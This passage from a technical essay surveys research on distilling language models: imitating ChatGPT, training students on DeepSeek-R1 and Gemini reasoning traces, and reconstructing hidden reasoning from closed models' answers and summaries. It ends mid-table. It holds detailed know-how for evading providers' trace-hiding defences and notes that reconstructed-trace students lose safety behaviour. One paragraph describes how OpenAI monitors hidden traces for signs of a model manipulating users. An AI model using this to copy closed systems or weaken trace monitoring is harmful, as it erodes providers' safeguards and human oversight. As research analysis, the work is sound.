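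Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by making their own copies of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. All of this data was already public, so they didn't need OpenAI's API.

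The copies looked impressive at first. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Gudibande and colleagues then ran three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). On all three, the copies did the same as or worse than the original LLaMA, and adding more ChatGPT conversations didn't help. Using a larger base model steadily raised the scores. It also raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers, while adding more imitation data left those ratings fairly flat.

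They got a very different result when they copied a single skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, and trained LLaMA on those instead. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
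| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The 13B model closed almost two thirds of its gap to ChatGPT when trained on the narrow data and lost ground when trained on the broad data. Some of that loss may come from the style of its answers, because the test counts only exact matches and a chatty reply can score zero even if it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational style of the training data and the format of the tests, but that can't explain why the crowd workers were so impressed.

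The explanation came from measuring style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and a copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The original LLaMA used an authoritative tone in 57% of its answers, and the copy did so in 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best copy both wrote an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the copy's was completely wrong, but a crowd worker without technical training would have struggled to tell which was right.

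Copying style has some value. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining questionable requests, so they produced less toxic text. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a competitor with an equally good base model could easily copy an assistant's manner without paying people to write examples. They argued that a company is well protected if its advantage is a stronger base model, but more exposed if it has only added private fine-tuning data to a model anyone can get.

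Their experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and only supervised fine-tuning. They noted that a competitor might do better by using the teacher model for reinforcement learning. UltraFeedback did this later that year with grades from GPT-4.

### Why style is easier to copy than knowledge

Thousands of ChatGPT's answers open with an overview and continue with a list, so fine-tuning on them repeatedly trains the student model to use that format. A particular fact may appear in only one answer. A fairly small dataset is therefore enough to teach the style, but it covers a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues put imitation datasets at about a thousandth of the size of the text a base model is trained on.

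*LIMA* (2023) called a strong version of this idea the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities from its original training text, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and *LIMA* used 1,000.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can also teach a student model to guess. Suppose a training example pairs a question about where the town of Benedict is with the answer "Hubbard County". A student that already has this fact in its parameters learns to produce it. After many such examples, a student that lacks the facts can instead learn to answer questions about places with a confident place name, even when it has no basis for the answer. Gudibande and colleagues, who credit this argument to John Schulman, an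 OpenAI co-founder, and others, suggested that it may even be better not to imitate a model with more knowledge than the student.

They didn't test the argument directly, but Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did. They put factual questions to Google's PaLM 2-S many times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Across all the training runs, a simple formula fitted its test accuracy, in percent, quite well:

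$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned so far. Learning a known example helped the model about as much as learning an unknown one hurt it.

The worst damage came from long training on unknown facts alone. After 50 passes through those facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had consistently got right before fine-tuning. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, it still got 95.6% of those questions right, because it hadn't yet learned most of the unknown facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives evidence that the damage may occur because the words of a newly learned answer become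 more probable even in unrelated contexts.

A competitor can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early, or by first testing the student model and removing training examples that contain facts it lacks. But then the teacher's answers add no new facts and only help the student use what it already has.

### Orca and longer explanations

In June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft replied to Gudibande and colleagues with *Orca*. The Berkeley team had said that copying ChatGPT broadly would take far more data than anyone had, and better and more varied data too. The Microsoft team set out to collect it. They gathered about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4 to tasks from Flan, a large public collection. They also added instructions that drew out longer answers, such as telling the models to think step by step and justify their responses.

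Orca had the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base as Vicuna, but it did much better on tests of reasoning. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 49.7%, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna and 48.9% for ChatGPT. On AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, it scored 41.7%, compared with 29.3% for Vicuna and 47.2% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored well above all three models on both tests.

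So a student with a weak base model could gain ability from text alone. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the explanations, because Orca also had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, and Flan's tasks are more like test questions than ShareGPT's conversations are. Gudibande and colleagues had already seen large gains from training data that resembled the test. Still, *Orca* pointed toward the later standard method of training on the teacher's full reasoning trace.

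### When answers help a student, and when they harm it

Two of the Berkeley findings have held up in larger experiments with newer models. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large open-weight Qwen3 model answer 1.3 million general prompts with its reasoning switched off, then trained students of five sizes on the answers. On open-ended math problems, the smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 17.7%, the largest, with 14 billion, scored 53.6%, and the teacher scored 92.1%. The students were trained on identical data, so the difference between them came from the base model.

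Narrow data again worked better than broad data. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 66.3% on the same problems after training on only 300,000 answers, all to math questions. Adding the teacher's reasoning traces raised most scores further, but the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the answers. With the same training computation, a competitor could usually do as well or better by training a larger student on answers alone. These comparisons are between trained students, so they don't measure how much any of them improved on its base model.

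The student also has to be able to learn from the answers. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, had nine teachers answer the same math questions, kept only the questions that all nine got right, and trained students on each teacher's answers. The teachers with the best test scores didn't reliably produce the best students. The researchers then estimated how much the student would have to change to learn each correct answer, and trained it on answers that required little change. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 89.4% on grade-school math. The same student scored only 20.6% when trained on answers chosen by a simpler measure of how predictable it found them, even though those answers were also all correct.

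*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) found a similar pattern on a test of learning from supplied documents. Fine-tuning on the strongest teacher's answers raised the student's score from 13.7 to 19.7, while fine-tuning instead on a weaker teacher's answers to the same questions raised it to 22.8.

Fine-tuning a model on another model's text can damage unrelated abilities. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to show concern for animal welfare. The model lost more accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when GPT-4.1 had rewritten the training answers than when the Qwen model had rewritten them itself. Text from a stronger Claude model also lowered the score, while text from another Qwen model did little harm. In a separate experiment with Claude-written training data, mixing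 in answers to unrelated prompts recovered most of the loss when the model being trained had written them, but not when Claude had. The experiments were small, but they suggest that a competitor copying a rival's chat answers should mix in some of its own model's output.

Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning traces can make a modern student model stop reasoning, a risk LLaMA didn't face because it didn't write traces to begin with. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions with explained answers but no traces. Qwen3-8B got better at chemistry but stopped reasoning on those questions. On grade-school math, which wasn't in the training data, it produced a proper trace only 60% of the time in one setup. Its accuracy there was 80% overall and 98% when it reasoned.

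Those answers came from a public dataset rather than a rival's chatbot, but a chat product that hides its reasoning produces examples in the same form. Twist and colleagues largely fixed the problem for most of the models with a small change. They left the empty reasoning section out of the training objective, so the student wasn't rewarded for skipping its reasoning.

### How chat compares with API access

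A competitor can get chat answers from a subscription, or from other users who publish their conversations. The main differences from an API are these:

| | API | Chat subscription | Published conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | From some models | No | No |
| Who writes the questions | The competitor | The competitor | Other users |
| Price | Per token | Flat monthly fee | Usually free |
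| Limit on volume | Mostly budget | Usage allowance | What users have shared |
| Can the provider block the competitor? | Yes | Yes | No |

Losing the probabilities matters little to a competitor today, since the strongest closed models have mostly stopped returning them through APIs too. The flat price matters more. A basic subscription to ChatGPT or Claude costs $20 a month, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The Korean news article *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'⋯챗GPT·클로드, 얼마나 쓸 수 있나* (최, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the $20 plan allowed about 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra every five hours for work on a user's own computer, and 250 to 2,000 to a smaller model.

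At the top of that range, someone who used every five-hour period for 30 days could send about 6,500 messages to Astra. At that rate, collecting 52,000 answers, as many as Alpaca's, would take eight months and cost $160. Through the API, 52,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $2,600 at Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, but the competitor would get them much sooner. These figures are rough because messages vary a lot in length and OpenAI may apply a weekly limit. Still, they show why a competitor might prefer to buy subscriptions in bulk, as some of those accused of copying Claude did.

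OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says that from December 2026, paid plans will switch to a single token allowance for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Instant chat won't count toward it. The allowance will therefore restrict long, difficult work more than quick answers, which a competitor can probably get most easily from an open-weight model.

A provider has much less control over conversations that users publish. After ShareGPT, researchers assembled larger collections. *WildChat* (2024) gathered a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and release their chats. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size that covers 25 models. WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later data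 and left out everything from September 2024 on to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

These collections are free, but a competitor can't choose the questions, and training on broad conversations failed to improve LLaMA in 2023. The collections also go out of date. The first million WildChat conversations took 13 months to collect, while open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. By the time such a collection is finished, a competitor could probably ask an open-weight model its own questions and get answers as good as most of those in the collection.

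## Visible reasoning: DeepSeek-R1 and s1

The 2023 copies of ChatGPT were trained on finished answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write a long trace working through the problem before they answer, and some developers let users read it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with six smaller models trained on R1's traces. The best of the six scored about seven points below R1 on a math competition.

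### Six students of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained how the teacher had learned to reason. DeepSeek trained its large base model, V3-Base, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer responses, check its work and try other approaches, although this stage of training included no examples of these. DeepSeek then added some example traces and further training, partly to make the reasoning readable. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8%.

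To make training data for the students, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt many problems several times each and kept only the correct responses. This gave about 600,000 traces with answers, mostly in math and code, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. Generating the full set of about 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $215,000 at GPT-6 Astra's API price, not counting the discarded attempts.

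DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on this set, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in percent on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
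| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at competition math but did much worse on GPQA's science questions, probably because they depend more on factual knowledge and a model that small can't hold much of it.

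DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone would work as well. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on math, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one, and also scored lower on the other tests. The 25.6-point gap is an estimate of the imitable signal in R1's traces when the alternative is reinforcement learning. The gap falls to 22.6 points if the alternative is Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that was already available and scored 50.0%. A competitor could also run reinforcement learning on a distilled student, which DeepSeek left to others to test.

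### A thousand traces from a Google model

A competitor may need far less data than DeepSeek used. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in math, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them through its API, which at the time returned the full reasoning. They removed most questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long reasoning traces.

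Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini. The researchers raised it to 56.7% with a method they call budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often made it recheck its work.

Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the selected thousand, and produced a model that scored 53.3% on AIME. A thousand examples chosen at random from the better-formatted ones gave only 36.7%, so the selection seems to have mattered. These comparisons are rough because AIME has only 30 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's score runs from 13 points below the selected thousand's to 20 points above it.

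### How results grow with data

A smaller student kept improving for much longer. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, teachers and answers. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B, a later open-weight model from Alibaba, as the teacher. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its scores grew with the number of examples it saw:

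| Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Most of the gain in science came from the first 12,000 examples, while math and programming kept improving with more examples. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions.

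R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B on several tests, but QwQ-32B produced better students, another case in which the best model was not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues also compared versions of the *s1* training set that had the same thousand questions but traces from different models. Students scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 with traces from either Gemini or R1, and 40.0% with traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 2025 exam, students scored 60.0% with R1's traces and 26.7% with Gemini's. Once R1's traces were free, a competitor gained nothing for this purpose by paying for a closed model's traces.

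### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Fine-tuning trains the student to predict every token in a trace, so it learns from each reasoning step as well as the final answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most 10 bits. The math examples in DeepSeek's data average about 6,100 tokens. If each token provides about 3 bits, as Toby Ord estimates for a well-trained model, an average example provides around 18,000 bits.

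The steps are also easier to learn than the answer. In one AIME question, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to find how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. A student model that sees only the answer, 809, can memorize it but learn little else from it. The trace that Muennighoff and colleagues print determines who wins with one counter, then two, then three. It lists the sizes at which the second player wins (2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on), finds that they all leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, and counts 404 sizes with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2. Each step is small enough for the student to predict from the ones before it, and the student can use the method of starting with small cases on other problems.

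Traces also contain mistakes and their corrections, which a polished answer leaves out. Guha and colleagues used words such as "wait" to find the self-correction in 12,000 traces and removed it. This cut the average length from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's AIME score fell from 34.0% to 5.0%, below the 15.0% it had scored before any training. Some of that drop may come from training on incomplete reasoning, rather than from losing the corrections. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to use websites from its teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5% of test tasks. It completed 33.6% when the training data had no reasoning, and at most 31.0% when the reasoning was cut off partway.

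A student model that has learned to write reasoning traces also does more computation on each question. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Extra computation helps much less when attempts can't build on each other. Taking the most common of 64 separate GPT-4o answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

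### Did the student already have the ability?

A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining text already contained a great deal of reasoning and that the traces only activated an existing ability, a claim similar to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis for chat. If so, the fine-tuned model copied very little of its ability from Gemini.

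A student model can learn from reasoning traces even when their answers are wrong. Only 53.6% of the traces in the *s1* training set reached a correct answer, according to an automated grader. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained some students only on wrong solutions. They had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 math problems 16 times each and sorted the attempts into right and wrong. Students trained on the wrong attempts got 94.7% of the improvement that others got from the right ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. One student's accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, so it had mostly learned a way of working rather than the answers.

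Traces can also improve a student model in subjects they don't cover. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training on 20,000 math traces raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model's score on AIME 2024 from 8.0% to 51.3%. Its score on GPQA, a science benchmark, also rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. Math traces contain little chemistry or biology, so the model presumably knew much of the science already and learned to use it better.

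The strongest evidence for real transfer comes from giving the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If a base model already has an ability, it should therefore show up given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's distilled student. Reinforcement learning didn't take the model beyond what the base model could solve with many attempts, but the distilled student solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. This limit may not apply to all reinforcement learning, since *Curriculum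 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what a model could solve.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) concluded that distillation lets a model solve more problems because it adds knowledge, not because it teaches new reasoning patterns. The paper compared DeepSeek's distilled student with one trained only on questions that the base model could already answer at least occasionally. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples, probably many more than the other, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference between the two students.

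Yu and colleagues seem to disagree, because their student models improved after training only on problems that the base model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts. But they measured average accuracy per attempt, which can rise even if a model can't solve any new problems. Both results can be true if a few traces make an existing ability more reliable and many also add knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fit this pattern, scoring 50.0% on AIME after training on 1,000 traces and 72.6% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, although the teacher models also differed.

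A company that sells a closed model has almost no way to protect the first kind of gain, because a competitor can get it from almost any reasoning traces, including incorrect ones from a small open-weight model. Only the added knowledge requires a teacher model with knowledge the student lacks.

The source of the existing ability is also unclear. DeepSeek says the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it didn't collect them deliberately. As a check, it ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard chat version, so a model can develop some of this ability without training on a reasoning model's traces.

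### Why providers hide traces

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces from the start. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it published a few full traces as examples, but ChatGPT users saw only a summary written by a model. Developers using the API got no summary, according to the newsletter post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, although they paid for every reasoning token.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning traces. The company wanted to read the traces for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI couldn't train the traces to follow its content policies, and it didn't want users to see unfiltered ones. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison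 took the latter to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the reasoning. OpenAI does monitor traces, as it describes in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, so the safety reason wasn't just a pretext. To make up for hiding the traces, OpenAI trained o1 to include useful ideas from them in its answers, which also gives competitors some of the reasoning.

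Hiding the traces didn't keep the lead for long. R1 matched o1 on AIME four months later, mainly through reinforcement learning by DeepSeek's account.

Google and Anthropic were more open at first, so researchers could train on traces from Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025, Google switched to summaries for Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic began summarizing the longer traces of Claude 4. As of late 2026, all three companies still appear to withhold their leading models' full traces. In October, *TraceForge* (2026) paired answers from Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning generated by another model. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, it could use the model's own traces.

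Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read its full reasoning traces, because no provider shortens them. Hiding a closed model's traces therefore mainly protects capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

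## Hidden reasoning: what answers and summaries still teach

A provider that hides its model's reasoning traces still has to return an answer, and the leading providers also return a reasoning summary. Training a student model directly on these outputs often makes it worse. However, a competitor can have another model reconstruct the missing steps and train the student on those. In experiments published in 2026, this gave students much of the benefit of training on real traces. The experiments also suggest that a free open-weight model would often have been as good a teacher as the closed one.

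### What a customer sees

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tried to copy the reasoning ability of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Its summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and its hidden traces were typically about four times as long. The researchers could tell how long the traces were because OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning and reports how many tokens it used.

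One of their examples is a question about two vectors, $a=(1,2)$ and $b=(-3,2)$. The task is to find the number $k$ that makes $ka+b$ point in the same or the opposite direction as $a-3b$. GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists what it plans to do (compute both vectors, set up a proportion, solve it) and contains almost no math. The algebra is in the answer. The two vectors are $(k-3,\,2k+2)$ and $(10,-4)$, which are parallel if

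$$\frac{k-3}{10}=\frac{2k+2}{-4}$$

and this gives $k=-1/3$.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to turn the question, summary and answer into a full trace. For the vector question, it wrote a long monologue that states when two vectors are parallel, works toward the proportion, discusses whether a negative multiple counts and checks the result. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely this resembles the real trace, but a competitor only needs it to be good training material. The model writing the trace can be much weaker than the teacher, because explaining a known solution is easier than finding one.

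### How the reconstruction works

To learn this task, a model needs examples of full traces paired with their summaries. OpenAI doesn't publish these pairs, so Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1 as a stand-in. They took 10,000 questions from a public dataset that includes R1's traces and answers, and had a small Qwen model summarize each trace in the style of OpenAI's summaries. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write R1's trace from the question, the summary and the answer.

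Next, they sent 10,000 different questions to GPT-5.4 mini. This cost $173.28, nearly all for output, including the reasoning they couldn't read. The same number of output tokens would cost roughly $1,900 at GPT-6 Astra's API price. The reconstruction model wrote a trace for each response, and the researchers fine-tuned two students on each trace followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answer.

They also tested the method with R1 as the teacher, treating its reasoning as hidden even though they could see its real traces. To make the test realistic, they trained the reconstruction model only on traces from a much weaker model, R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Its reconstructions averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's real traces. An ordinary Qwen model asked to write out the reasoning produced only about 1,000 tokens.

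Training on the reconstructions worked nearly as well as training on R1's real traces in one comparison and clearly less well in two others. On MATH500, which has 500 competition math problems, the Qwen student scored 71.8% with reconstructions and 72.2% with real traces. On JEEBench, which has harder questions in physics, chemistry and math, it scored 36.3% with reconstructions and 43.7% with real traces. The Llama student scored 50.2% on MATH500 with reconstructions and 59.6% with real traces.

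### What the students learned from GPT-5.4 mini

The table gives the students' scores in percent. The reconstructions come from a model that learned from R1's traces.

| Training material | Qwen 7B, MATH500 | Qwen 7B, JEEBench | Llama 8B, MATH500 | Llama 8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
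| Reconstructed traces | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's traces alone | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Fine-tuning on answers made both students worse, and adding summaries left the Qwen student barely able to do math. Zhang and colleagues don't fully explain this, but the vector example suggests that a student imitating the summaries learns to write that it will set up a proportion instead of setting one up. Summaries of R1's traces did much less damage, leaving the Qwen student at 63.0% on MATH500.

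Reconstructing the traces made this harmful material useful. Training on them raised the Qwen student's score by 7.6 points on MATH500 and 16.1 points on JEEBench compared with training on answers alone. The student still scored far below GPT-5.4 mini's 91.4% and 85.1%.

But the last row of the table shows that the students could have learned about as much without GPT-5.4 mini. With R1's traces as the substitute, the imitable signal in GPT-5.4 mini's output was 3.8 points for the Qwen student on MATH500 and zero on JEEBench. It was negative on both tests for the Llama student. The 3.8 points could be due to chance, because a score on 500 problems has a margin of error of nearly four points. The comparison also slightly favors the reconstructions, which used 10,000 R1 traces as well as 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini.

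GPT-5.4 mini's output added little because the model was no better than R1, which scored 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the closed model is much stronger than any open one. They approximated that case by training the reconstruction model on traces from R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student. The Qwen student scored 19.7% on JEEBench after training on the weak model's traces and 31.6% after training on the reconstructions. A competitor with nothing better than the weak model would therefore gain about 12 points by using GPT-5.4 mini's output. However, most of that gain made up for the harm done by the weak model's traces, since the student scored 28.3% without this training.

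The Qwen student's MATH500 score also rose with more queries, from 67.0% with 5,000 to 80.8% with 15,000. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a student on an equally large set of R1's traces, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement required GPT-5.4 mini.

The method didn't work for programming. The Qwen student's score on LiveCodeBench stayed at 28.9%, and the Llama student's fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. R1's real traces also lowered the Llama student's score, so the reconstructions weren't the only problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect the style of reasoning suited math better than code.

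### Reconstructing from answers alone

A provider could stop returning summaries, as OpenAI did for developers who used o1 in 2024, but this would help only a little. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed traces from GPT-5.4 mini's answers without the summaries, the students scored two to five points lower on MATH500 and JEEBench.

In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a better way to reconstruct reasoning from answers alone. They gave the same questions to DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models that show their reasoning. For each answer, they kept the real reasoning trace and had other models invent alternatives that led to the same answer. They then used direct preference optimization, the method behind Zephyr, to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer the real trace. This single model could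 reconstruct reasoning for any teacher, including teachers it hadn't seen in training.

Shen and colleagues tested whether an answer reveals anything about how the teacher reasoned. They reconstructed traces for the same problem from different teachers' answers, using only cases where the final results agreed. Another model then judged which reconstruction was closer to a given teacher's real trace. It picked the one based on that teacher's own answer 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was about 61% for MiMo, a model family they had left out of the training. Answers therefore contain some information about how a teacher reasons, though the effect is modest and may partly reflect phrasing and notation.

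Training on 5,000 traces reconstructed from DeepSeek's answers raised the MATH500 score of a small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 15.0% to 33.2%. Training on DeepSeek's real traces raised it only to 23.0%. Across four teachers and three math and science tests, reconstructions led to higher scores than the real traces in 10 of 12 comparisons.

A reconstruction can't contain more of the teacher's reasoning than the real trace, so something else must explain why students learned more from it. A very small student may learn more easily from text written by a 4-billion-parameter model than from a much larger model's traces. In that case, some of the benefit came from the reconstruction model, and a competitor could have gotten it without the teacher. The main comparisons don't settle this, because none of the students trained on the reconstruction model's own solutions to the same questions.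 Each score also comes from a single training run.

Shen and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model. Training on reconstructions raised the student's score by 8.93 points on grade-school math and 6.40 points on MATH500, compared with training on the model's answers alone. As with GPT-5.4 mini, the relevant comparison for a competitor is with an open-weight teacher. Students of the four open teachers gained much more, but they started from an untrained model, so the figures aren't comparable.

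Students also learned less of the teacher's caution from reconstructions than from real traces. For three of the four teachers, students trained on reconstructions gave fewer safe responses to a set of harmful requests. With GLM as the teacher, for example, 11.7% of responses were safe after training on reconstructions, compared with 21.9% after training on real traces.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

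A company that wants the best possible model will follow fine-tuning on reconstructed traces with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier studies of distillation defenses tested the student before this stage. They say Anthropic did the same in the distillation tests it describes in its August 2026 risk report.

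They first compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same questions. Averaged over three sets of math problems, the small open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B scored 19.8% after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.5% after distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model tested. DeepSeek had found the opposite with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its early reinforcement learning recipe may explain part of the difference. A Qwen model of the same size trained with a later recipe averaged 93.6% on these problem sets, compared with 91.4% for DeepSeek's distilled model.

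Javaheri and colleagues tested summaries using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, because its full reasoning was available for comparison. A smaller Qwen model summarized each trace, describing the steps in words and keeping the key results but leaving out the full derivations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then expanded each summary into a full solution. It only followed a prompt, whereas the model that Zhang and colleagues used was specially trained for this task. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on either the real traces or the expanded summaries, and continued training it with reinforcement learning.

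The table gives the student's scores in percent. Minerva Math and MATH500 both contain competition problems.

| Stage | Training material | Grade-school math | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
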